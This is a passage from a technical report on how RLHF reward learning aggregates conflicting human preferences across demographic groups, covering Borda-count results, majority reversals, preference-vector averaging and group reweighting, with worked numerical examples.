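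They also found that the models' answers for subgroups were inconsistent with their answers for the larger groups containing them. When a profile contained only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice. Once the researchers added religion, its main answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Adding religion only divides the same people into smaller groups, so in a real survey the totals would have to agree. This is another reason not to treat a model's answers for a subgroup as a substitute for asking its members.

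Zhong and colleagues measured uniformity differently, by counting how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers were. They defined the centre as the group's median answer to each question. If the model's answers were those of another random member of the group, this would happen about half the time. When models were given a demographic profile, it happened for 80.8% of people with GPT-5.1, 83.2% with Qwen2.5-72B, and 66.2% on average across all seven models.

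The researchers call this stereotyping, and it is a fault if the aim is to reproduce a varied group. But a model given only someone's labels has no information about how that person differs from others who share them. If it always gave the answers at the group's centre, which may be a sensible guess about a stranger, it would score close to 100% on this measure. The high rates therefore show that the models fail to reproduce the variation within groups, but they don't show that the models use the labels poorly.

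When the same study replaced the demographic profile with a conversation of several turns, the average rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, and GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that dialogue preserves more of a person's individuality, but their evidence does not go that far. GPT-5 wrote the users' side of these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so there is little reason to expect the conversations to contain anything more about the real person's values. GPT-5.1's answers also moved away from the group's centre without moving closer to the real people, whom they matched slightly less well with conversations (0.54 and 0.57, for two topics) than with no information (0.58).

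A smaller check used 80 real conversations from PRISM, which avoids the problem of invented dialogue. Three of the four models tested gave answers significantly further from the group's centre when given the conversation than when given the profile. However, the test again measured distance from the group, not closeness to the person.

### Training on a group's most common answer

Some methods remove disagreement within a group before training starts. Zhao and colleagues built preference data for 13 groups from the Pew questions, always using the group's most common answer as the chosen one and another answer as the rejected one. They tuned four language models to each group and measured how often each model favoured the group's most common answer on 265 new questions.

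Naming the group in the prompt barely improved predictions. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the untuned models picked a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time without a label and 30.2% of the time with one. Training with DPO raised accuracy to 40.6%. The comparison is uneven, since the label was one line and the training data contained between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs per group, but it shows that models can learn group averages that a label alone does not elicit.

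With equal amounts of data, the models improved about three times as much for women as for men, and the gap between their scores for Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled. Zhao and colleagues say one possible cause of these differences is that members of some groups agree with each other more than members of others do, but they did not test this.

They write that their construction discards disagreement within groups "entirely". Applied to the running example, it would make every training pair for group A favour x. The resulting model could get a perfect score for A while giving 41.7% of the group an answer they don't want.

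Other researchers try to keep the disagreement. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimated how people in 131 countries would answer 2,088 survey questions. In 56.8% of country-question pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so a single answer per country would usually miss a large minority. Their method splits each country into demographic groups and has a language model write several different perspectives for each group. A second model predicts answers from each perspective, and the method averages the predictions.

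To test whether the variety within groups mattered, the researchers compared writing several perspectives per group with writing only one. They measured how far the predicted answers were from the real ones using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. With Qwen2.5-7B, writing several perspectives reduced the average distance from 0.381 to 0.267 for demographic groups and from 0.314 to 0.211 for whole countries. The real answers came from individual survey records, which covered 79% of the groups.

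Averaging several predictions tends to produce a more spread-out prediction, which alone could help if the originals were too confident. Two results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the improvement. On questions where one answer dominates, the method's predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of other methods. Results also usually got worse when the researchers kept several perspectives but dropped the demographic groups. However, a language model invents the perspectives, and the method weights them equally within each group because it has no data on how common each one is. The method can better estimate how divided a group is without identifying which members disagree.

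The method also did slightly better when every group had the same weight than when groups were weighted by estimated population. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance on the full set of questions was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to larger prediction errors in the groups that get more weight under population weighting, and they say that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness.

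### Why the findings conflict

*Beyond Demographics* found that labels add almost nothing to predictions for new people, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that they improve most models' predictions. The text-only model in *Beyond Demographics* had already learned from thousands of ratings how people typically respond, so a label could help only by distinguishing between people. The models in Zhong and colleagues' World Values Survey experiment had no such training, so a profile could also help them predict typical answers. The first study covered US annotators and four attributes, while the second covered several continents and included occupation and immigration status. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference in results.

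Even studies of annotators conflict on some points. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic information improves predictions of individual ratings, and that predictions made with identification numbers are worse than those made from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues note these findings in the 2025 paper and suggest that the data sets and model designs may explain the conflict, but they leave this to future work.

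The topic probably explains part of the disagreement. When Wu and colleagues added religion and ethnicity to predictions based on age and gender, the distance to real answers fell by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 on the broad set of questions. In their 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues used a broad collection of toxic comments, and they expected group layers to help more with comments about the groups themselves. If x is the reply that draws on religious faith, a label for religion may well help the developer even if a label for age does not.

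Results also conflict on how much it helps to model individuals instead of groups. Adding each person's identification number greatly improved predictions in *Beyond Demographics*, but in *PRISM-X* the component for individual preferences added little to pooled training. The amount of data per person was similar, averaging about 56 and 46 ratings respectively (own calculation). One possible reason for the difference is that an identification number lets a model learn how someone uses a rating scale. Knowing that someone rarely gives the highest score, for instance, helps predict their ratings but not which of two answers they would choose. Another is that participants in *PRISM-X* judged new conversations two years after their original ratings, and their preferences may have changed.

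## How group size decides when one reward serves everyone

When one reward serves everyone and there are only two answers, every comparison counts once, so a group's pull on the result is its mass multiplied by its average lean. Group A leans towards x by 16.7 points and group B leans towards y by 100, which gives a pull of 0.10 for x and 0.40 for y (own calculation). Answer y therefore wins by 0.30, or 65% to 35%.

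Real prompts have many more than two possible answers. Once there is a third, a majority that agrees on its favourite can lose.

### A third answer changes the winner

Suppose we add an answer z to the running example. A1 ranks the answers x, z, y, while A2 and B rank them y, x, z. Everyone's preference between x and y stays the same, so 65% of people still prefer y to x.

| Answer | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against z | Average win share |
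|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 35% | 100% | 67.5% |
| y | 65% | – | 65% | 65% |
| z | 0% | 35% | – | 17.5% |

Suppose the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model. With z's score fixed at 0, y scores 1.51 and x scores 1.59, so x ranks first. The fitted model predicts that x beats y 51.9% of the time, when the true figure is 35%, that x beats z 83.1% of the time instead of 100%, and that y beats z 81.9% of the time instead of 65% (own calculation). No three scores can match all three true percentages, and the scores that minimise the loss put x and y in the wrong order.

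The gap between x and y is small, so weak training would leave both answers common. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, then after training with k = 1 it gives x in 47% of replies and y in 43%. After training with k = 50, it gives x in 98% (own calculation).

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues tested a case with the same structure on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). The prompt asked for a favourite colour. Of the simulated voters, 40% ranked red first, then green, then blue, and 60% ranked blue first, then red, then green. After RLHF on 2,048 comparisons, the model answered red almost every time. When the researchers removed green and repeated the experiment, the model almost never answered red. A different training method, which looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in majority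 votes, produced blue both times.

The voters were synthetic and the answers were single words, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often the reversal happens with real prompts. It does confirm that the reversal still occurs after the whole training procedure.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The winner in the table is the answer with the highest average win share. This follows from a result in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count when the choices depend on something the model cannot see. They call this "hidden context". In the running example it is the voter's identity, but it can also be the day of the week or the instructions a voter was following.

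The theorem assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. The theorem holds without the penalty whenever a best fit exists.

The proof extends the balancing argument for two answers. Without the penalty, the pushes on the score of an answer a balance when the wins that the model predicts for a equal its actual wins:

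Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c).

Both sums run over all answers c, including a itself, which adds half a win to each side and so makes no difference. In the example, the model gets x's win rates against y and z wrong, predicting 0.519 and 0.831 when the true rates are 0.35 and 1, but both pairs add up to 1.35.

Define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), the number of wins the model predicts for an answer with score t. It is the same function for every answer, and it rises with t. An answer with a higher score therefore has more predicted wins, and since predicted and actual totals are equal, it has more actual wins too. So ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win share.

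Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results and credit Anderson and colleagues with stating the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009. Most earlier versions assumed that choices actually come from a Bradley–Terry model. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to a population like A and B, where each person always picks the same option from a given pair.

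### How large a majority has to be

The Borda count can also be calculated voter by voter. With three answers, each voter gives 1 point to their favourite, half a point to their second choice and nothing to their last. The average for x is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × ½ = 0.675, as before. x wins because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas A1 ranks y last.

This result has some merit. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to pick compromises. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In my example, x would be a fair compromise if z were a serious option, but z is nobody's favourite, and its only effect is to hurt y.

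A majority is certain to get its favourite only if it is large enough. Suppose a group with mass m ranks y first. In the worst case, everyone else ranks y last, so y's average win share is m. A rival does best if the group ranks it second and everyone else ranks it first. With n answers, the rival's average win share is then 1 − m/(n − 1), so y is certain to win only if m is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold is one half with two answers, two thirds with three and 90% with ten (own calculation). The 65% who want y fall just short of two thirds. But a much smaller group will often win if the other voters are divided or don't rank its favourite last.

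When groups are equal in size, chance may decide which answer the model gives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also simulated three equal groups whose rankings formed a cycle, so that each colour beat one rival and lost to the other. The three colours had equal Borda counts, yet RLHF produced a model that always answered green.

The smaller group doesn't always fare worse, although this is hard to measure. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a dialogue experiment with minorities of 1% and 10%, in which the majority's average scores were negative and the minority's were positive. But the experiment represented each group with a different reward model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding a constant to a reward can change its sign without changing any choice, so we can't tell from the signs which group got more of what it wanted.

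Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the example, supporters of y could claim to prefer z to x. Each false claim lowers x's average without affecting y's, and y wins if more than 5% of the population, or about one in 13 of y's supporters, misreport this way (own calculation).

### Where the theorem stops holding

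Developers usually sample the answers they compare from a language model, which produces some kinds much more often than others, so they don't compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, in which an answer's Borda count is its chance of beating a randomly sampled answer. If x and y are equally common in the example, x wins only when z makes up more than 30% of the samples (own calculation), so the winner depends on how often the model produces z as well as on the voters' preferences.

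Paraphrases cause a similar problem. Suppose the language model also produces y′, a rewording of y, and voters are evenly split between the two versions. The average win share drops to 56.7% for x and 60% for y, so y now wins. If the model rewords z instead, x rises to 78.3% and y stays at 65% (own calculation). Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer must choose how to measure the similarity between answers.

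Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this results in the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, y wins two contests, x wins one and z wins none, so y comes first. This preprocessing helps the majority here, but it also discards A1's votes on every pair where A1 loses.

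The assumption that each answer can have any score is the least realistic one, because a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues prove that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every voter agrees about them. Training finds the best overall fit, so many comparisons that pull the weights one way can outweigh a unanimous pair that pulls them the other way. Later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

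### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college to illustrate another problem. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and would rather see something else, the chatbot learns to leave the information out. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

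If leaving the information out saves each high-income student an inconvenience of 1, including it raises average utility when it is worth more than 4 to each low-income student (own calculation). The comparisons would be the same whether it was worth 4 or 400. In the voter-by-voter version of the Borda count, a favourite gets 1 point however much the voter cares, so an answer's score depends on its place in each person's ranking.

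Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from such comparisons in general. Suppose half of a population would gain 3 from one answer rather than another, and the other half would lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In a second population, half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Voters split evenly in both populations, so a method that uses only their choices must rank the answers the same way both times, and it will be wrong at least once.

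The learned ranking can go against both the majority and average utility. In another of their examples, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. A majority prefers a to each of the others, and a also has the highest average utility (6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c). But b wins the Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to c.

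Under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individuals' departures from that average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet the same-distribution assumption, because information about the grant divides students far more than most other content would.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can be reasonable. Asking people how much they care would give them a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, which can reveal that an answer is divisive.

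### When some groups supply more comparisons

So far, each group's share of the comparisons has matched its mass. Theoretical work often assumes this. For example, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) draws a voter uniformly at random for every comparison. If the shares differ from the masses, the learner weights each group by its share of the comparisons rather than by its mass.

Return to x and y alone, and suppose that B supplies only 10% of the comparisons although it makes up 40% of the population. The measured support for x is then

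0.90 × 0.583 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.525,

up from 0.35. A reward model would now score x above y, although 65% of people still prefer y. The result flips when B's share falls below 14.3% (own calculation). Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

The error would disappear if both sides had the same average, as with recruiting too many members of A1 within A. The same reasoning applies to individuals who answer more often. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calculated one statistic for 44 cases twice, once weighting comparisons equally and once weighting annotators equally. The averages for each category of cases differed by less than one point. Prolific annotators evidently had little effect on that statistic, but 44 cases are too few to establish that they rarely matter.

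Labels let a developer see an imbalance between A and B, and a developer who also knows the groups' sizes can correct it by reweighting the comparisons.

Each group's share of the comparisons also matters less when the prompt reveals which preferences apply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons about helpfulness and a smaller set about harmlessness. Giving the harmlessness data two or three times its normal weight improved average accuracy on the two kinds. Raising the weight to ten times normal increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

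A likely reason is that the two sets contained different kinds of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on both sets could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To study real conflict, the researchers had to relabel half of the data so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied.

### A simulation with three equal groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure the harm that a single reward does to minorities. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers trained a simple reward model on three quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest.

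The model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the group the paper calls the majority, and 41.2% and 40.3% for the two it calls minorities. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate model for each, overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best and worst group fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

The paper concludes that majorities dominate reward learning, but no group in its simulation was a majority. All three groups had 20 raters, and each rater judged a similar number of prompts, so neither group size nor each group's share of the comparisons can explain why one group did better.

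Averaging preferences can't explain an accuracy below 50% either, because a model that always picks the more popular of two answers agrees with at least half of the voters. The low figure could come from chance or a poor fit. The model had 768 inputs and only about 728 training comparisons, so it could easily fit noise in the data. The test set contained about 243 comparisons from 15 raters, which gives the overall accuracy a margin of error of at least 6 points either way. For the 15.9-point gap between groups, the margin is about 15 points (own calculation, assuming equal numbers of test comparisons per group). The paper reports no margins of error.

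Sampling error of that size can't easily explain the improvement from separate models, and it is plausible that one model struggles to serve both people who want short answers and people who want long ones. But the raters were programmed to disagree, and the researchers never trained a language model on the rewards. The case that group size matters rests on the theorem and the arithmetic, and a useful simulation would have to vary group sizes.

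## Why divided groups lose influence when preference vectors are averaged

So far each answer has had its own separate score, but real reward models compute scores from features of an answer, such as how detailed or how warm it is. In the simplest version, each voter has a preference vector, which is a list of weights on the features. The voter's score for an answer is the sum of each feature times its weight. A developer who has estimated everyone's vector can combine them by averaging the weights. A group's influence on this average depends on its size and on how closely its members' vectors point in the same direction.

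### Averaging the weights

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns driverless cars. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people around the world chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, such as killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating a preference vector for each participant and averaging the vectors. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), a car facing a dilemma would then score each outcome with the averaged vector and choose the higher-scoring one.

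Averaging can produce sensible compromises. Suppose everyone gives each death a weight of −1, but people disagree about who should bear the risk. If the victims are pedestrians, 60% of people add 1.5 to an outcome's score and 40% subtract 1.5. The majority would rather the car kill two pedestrians than one passenger, and would win a vote on it. In the averaged vector, the weight on pedestrians shrinks to 0.3, while the weight on deaths stays at −1. The car then saves the greater number, and the majority's view about pedestrians matters only when both options kill the same number of people (own calculation).

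Feffer and colleagues study a population with a majority group and a minority group to find out how often each gets the outcome it prefers. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector. All vectors have a length of 1, because only a vector's direction affects how it ranks outcomes.

A voter's choice between two outcomes depends on the difference between their features, which is also a vector. The voter prefers the first outcome if this difference points within 90 degrees of the voter's preference vector. Two voters whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree when the difference falls into one of two wedges, each φ degrees wide. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, then

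agreement = 1 − φ/180.

Voters at 60 degrees agree on two thirds of comparisons and voters at 90 degrees on half, while voters with opposite vectors never agree.

### Why a minority wins less than its share

The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors. It sides with the minority on the disputes that fall between the average and the majority's vector, so

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority).

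If a minority of 30% has a vector at 90 degrees to the majority's, the average has a component of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's. The average is then 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 23.2/90, or 25.8%, of disputes. At 150 degrees, the minority's vector points mostly against the majority's. It reduces the component in the majority's direction from 0.7 to 0.44 and adds a perpendicular component of only 0.15. The average is then 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 18.8/150, or 12.5%, of disputes. The table gives results for other angles, calculated for this report from the formulas of Feffer and colleagues.

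| Angle between groups | Comparisons in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33.3% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 66.7% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83.3% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. If we draw both vectors from the same starting point, the tip of the average lies on the straight line between their tips, 30% of the way from the majority's. But the share of disputes depends on the angle covered, and a step near either end of the line covers a smaller angle than an equal step in the middle, which is closer to the starting point. The further apart the groups are, the more of the angle lies near the middle of the line, which the average doesn't reach when the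 minority is only 30%.

Whether this is unfair depends on what averaging is compared with. Averaging gives the minority less than a share proportional to its size, which is the standard Feffer and colleagues use. But a separate vote on each case would give the minority nothing. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean, another method they discuss, would also give it nothing, because with two united groups every median is the majority's weight. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide would give the minority exactly 30% on average.

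The exact percentages also depend on differences pointing in all directions equally often. The minority would win every disputed case if they all fell between the average and the majority's vector, and none if they all fell on the other side. Real dilemmas are unlikely to be spread evenly, so the table shows the method's tendency, not what a particular group would get.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) responds to the criticism by replacing the single averaged vector with voting rules for a long series of decisions. These rules guarantee that a group with 30% of the voters, if its members always agree, approves of at least 30% of the decisions. Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on Moral Machine data by training one model per country and having the models vote. Except where the models already had very similar preferences,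 the decisions satisfied them more equally than those of a single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country. Chandak and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they compared their rules with this pooled model, not with an average of vectors. Each country also votes as a single unit, so the test doesn't show how the rules affect people who disagree with their country's model.

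### When groups misreport their preferences

Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if groups can report any vector they like. They assume that each group wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector.

Suppose first that only the minority misreports. A 30% minority can turn the average at most 25.4 degrees away from the majority's reported vector, the angle whose sine is 0.3/0.7. To do so, it must report a vector 115.4 degrees from the majority's, which is at a right angle to the resulting average. If its true vector is 90 degrees from the majority's, it has to exaggerate, and the share of disputes it wins rises from 25.8% to 28.2%. If its true vector is at 150 degrees, it does better by reporting a more moderate one, which raises its share from 12.5% to 16.9% (own calculation). Moderation helps because a vector that points almost directly against the majority's mostly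 cancels part of it and does little to turn the average.

The majority has a much stronger response. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that makes the average equal to the majority's true vector. With the groups at 90 degrees and an honest minority, the majority rotates its reported vector 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority. The parts of the two reports perpendicular to the majority's true vector then cancel, and the minority wins no disputes (own calculation).

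Therefore, if the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues show that a stable outcome exists only if the groups are not too close to complete opposition. For a 30% minority, the limit is 154.6 degrees (own calculation). Beyond that angle, the majority's exaggerated report is rotated so far that the minority prefers to pull the average the other way, and the majority then has to adjust again.

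These results depend on voters being well informed. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group do not have to collude if everyone knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. People who compare chatbot answers usually know neither, and they can influence their estimated vectors only through many separate choices. The danger is greater when a developer announces the method in advance and a well-organised group takes part.

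### What division does to a group's weight

All of this assumes that the members of each group agree. Real labels usually cover people who disagree, as group A does in the running example. With only the answers x and y, A's pull on the result was 0.10 although its mass is 0.60, because the votes of A1 and A2 mostly cancelled. Preference vectors also cancel, but only in the directions where the members disagree.

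Suppose A's mass of 0.60 consists of two equal halves whose vectors point 60 degrees either side of the group's mean direction. Each half has a component of cos 60°, or 0.5, along the mean, and their sideways components cancel. A therefore contributes a vector of length 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the average. B, which is united and has a mass of 0.40, contributes a vector of length 0.40, so the smaller group has more influence than the larger one. If A's halves instead point θ degrees either side of the mean, A contributes 0.60 × cos θ, so B has more influence once θ exceeds 48.2 degrees, and A contributes nothing at 90 degrees (own calculation).

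Suppose answers have three features. The two halves of A give the first feature the same positive weight and the second feature opposite weights, while B cares only about the third. The average preference vector then has weights of 0.30, 0 and 0.40 on the three features. The table compares this case with a united A that cares only about the first feature. Its last two columns show how often the average ranks two answers in the same order as a voter (own calculation, using the agreement formula).

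| Case | Length of A's contribution | Agreement with each half of A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A united | 0.60 | 81.3% | 68.7% |
| A divided | 0.30 | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| A divided, vector rescaled | 0.60 | 63.7% | 68.7% |

A's members lose 21.6 points of agreement when the group is divided. A's contribution is half as long, although its mass stays the same. The whole loss comes from disagreement among A's members about the second feature, and B benefits although its members are not part of that disagreement.

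A developer who has group labels could restore A's weight by stretching its mean vector to full length before averaging, as in the last row. This takes 10.8 points from B and gives only 4.0 to each half of A. The halves agree with each other on just one third of comparisons, so A's mean vector is a compromise that neither would have chosen. Even if the developer ignored B and used that vector alone, each half would agree with it on only two thirds of comparisons, while a random guess would match half.

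There is also a case for letting a divided group's vector shrink. Among all vectors of the same length, the plain average has the highest mean cosine with the voters' own vectors, so on that measure it serves people best overall. In the example, the average person also agrees with it on 67.6% of comparisons, against 65.7% for the rescaled version (own calculation). Because A is divided, a shift towards its mean helps each member less than it would in a united group. This argument may persuade someone who cares only about how well the result suits individuals, but it will not persuade someone who thinks groups are entitled to influence in proportion to their size.

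A learner that sees one comparison per voter can't estimate individual vectors. It could fit one vector to each label's comparisons, but the length of a fitted vector depends on how predictable the group's choices are. In the running example, the best-fitting gap for A was 0.34 in favour of x, while B's had no upper limit because B was unanimous. If the fitted vectors were averaged without rescaling, B would dominate the average. Giving them all the same length avoids this but discards the only sign that A's members choose differently from one another.

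### When a fitted reward overrules everyone

Averaging does preserve unanimous preferences. If every voter's vector scores one answer above another, the average vector does too, because a sum of positive gaps is positive. This holds however the developer weights the groups.

Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's comparisons instead. If that reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features, it can reverse a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even with only two kinds of voter and everyone's complete ranking. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of similar losses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof uses an incorrect vector, but that it can be corrected and the result stands.

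A version with four answers shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of voters care only about detail, 40% care only about warmth, and each pair of answers is compared equally often. The last column gives each answer's score under the best-fitting linear reward, with answer 1 fixed at zero (own calculation).

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 92 | −0.008 |
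| 3 | 25 | 40 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 | 0.503 |

Everyone prefers answer 2 to answer 1 because it is more detailed and warmer, but its score is lower. The fitted weights are +0.0020 for each point of detail and −0.0048 for each point of warmth, so the reward penalises warmth even though nobody dislikes it.

The comparisons between answers 1, 3 and 4 explain the negative weight on warmth. Answer 3 is only 5 points more detailed than answer 1, but 60% of voters prefer it. If detail alone accounted for this, each point would need a weight of 0.081. Answer 4 has 60 more points of detail than answer 1, so the model would then predict that 99% of voters prefer it, when only 60% do. Answer 3 is also much less warm than answer 1, and the fit improves if a negative weight on warmth explains part of the preference for it. Answers 1 and 2 differ so little that getting their order wrong adds hardly anything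 to the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this as a limited budget. When voters disagree about a comparison, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, because it makes the model confidently wrong about some voters' preferences. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different answers, or in directions that come up often, have the most influence on how the fit sets those weights, and they can outweigh a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

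When every answer can have its own score, the Borda ranking from the previous section never reverses a unanimous preference. Reversals happen because all the scores have to be computed from shared weights. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. This works if each voter's ranking comes from some linear reward. However, in a population of two united groups, the rule adopts the majority's ranking, so the minority loses even the disputes that averaging would let it win.

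Nasipuri and colleagues looked for reversals in real data from a project in which each person in a group of five ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 of these ranking tasks, with 768 features per statement. The reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and sided with the minority on 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which looks for weights that reverse as few of these preferences as possible, lowered these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. The test used the same rankings as the fitting, so it doesn't establish that the new method would do better on unseen statements. It also counts every reversed majority as an error, although some reversals may be reasonable concessions to a minority.

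A more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and their examples use only two groups, one twice as large as the other. The number of answers in the examples grows with the degree, with four for a linear reward and eight for a quadratic one. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably limited weights. They expect it to hold for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but have not proved this.

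Changing the data can help even when changing the model doesn't. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, provided that the voters don't all share one direction. Equal coverage of directions isn't enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting, but covering the directions equally is harder because it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

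With such ideal data, the Bradley–Terry fit points in exactly the same direction as the average of the voters' preference vectors. If u is the score gap in favour of the answer that a voter chose, the loss for that comparison is

log(1 + exp(−u)) = log(2 cosh(u/2)) − u/2.

The first term is the same whichever answer the voter chose, and when all directions are equally common, its total depends only on the length of the fitted vector. The total of the second term is lowest when the fitted vector points along the sum of the voters' vectors (own calculation). With the ideal data, the fitted reward therefore preserves unanimous preferences, but it also has the other properties of averaging. A 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority again wins 25.8% of disputes, and a group whose halves point 60 degrees either side of its mean again has half the influence of a united group of the same size.

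## Weighting or protecting labelled groups when all get the same answer

When everyone has to get the same lottery, the labels in the training data can only change how the developer counts the votes. If the developer averages the two group averages, weighting each by its group's mass, the support for x is

0.60 × 0.583 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.35.

Pooling all the votes and ignoring the labels gives the same figure. This holds for any pair of answers and any number of groups, as long as each group's share of the comparisons equals its share of the population. For this reason, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe ordinary reward fitting in *MaxMin-RLHF* as an implicit average over groups. Labels change the result only if the developer uses them to correct a mismatch between these shares, or counts something other than individual votes.

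### Correcting the comparison shares

When B supplies only 10% of the comparisons, the measured support for x rises from 35% to 52.5%. The usual remedy is to weight each vote by the share its group should have, divided by the share it has. B's votes get a weight of 0.40/0.10, or 4, and A's get 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, which brings the support for x back to 35% (own calculation). Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, prove that this kind of weighted vote is right on average, whatever mix of groups takes part. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to evaluating language models, recruiting people by demographic group in the United States and the United Kingdom and then adjusting the results to match census data.

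Ueda and colleagues calculate the weights separately for each question, since a group may be over-represented on one question and under-represented on another. Preference data often contain only one vote per pair of answers, so a developer has to use the same weights for the whole data set. This is safe only if the groups judge similar prompts.

The correction also reduces precision when it relies heavily on a few voters. If B were as divided as A but supplied only 10% of the comparisons, the corrected estimate would have twice the variance of one from a proportional sample of the same size (own calculation).

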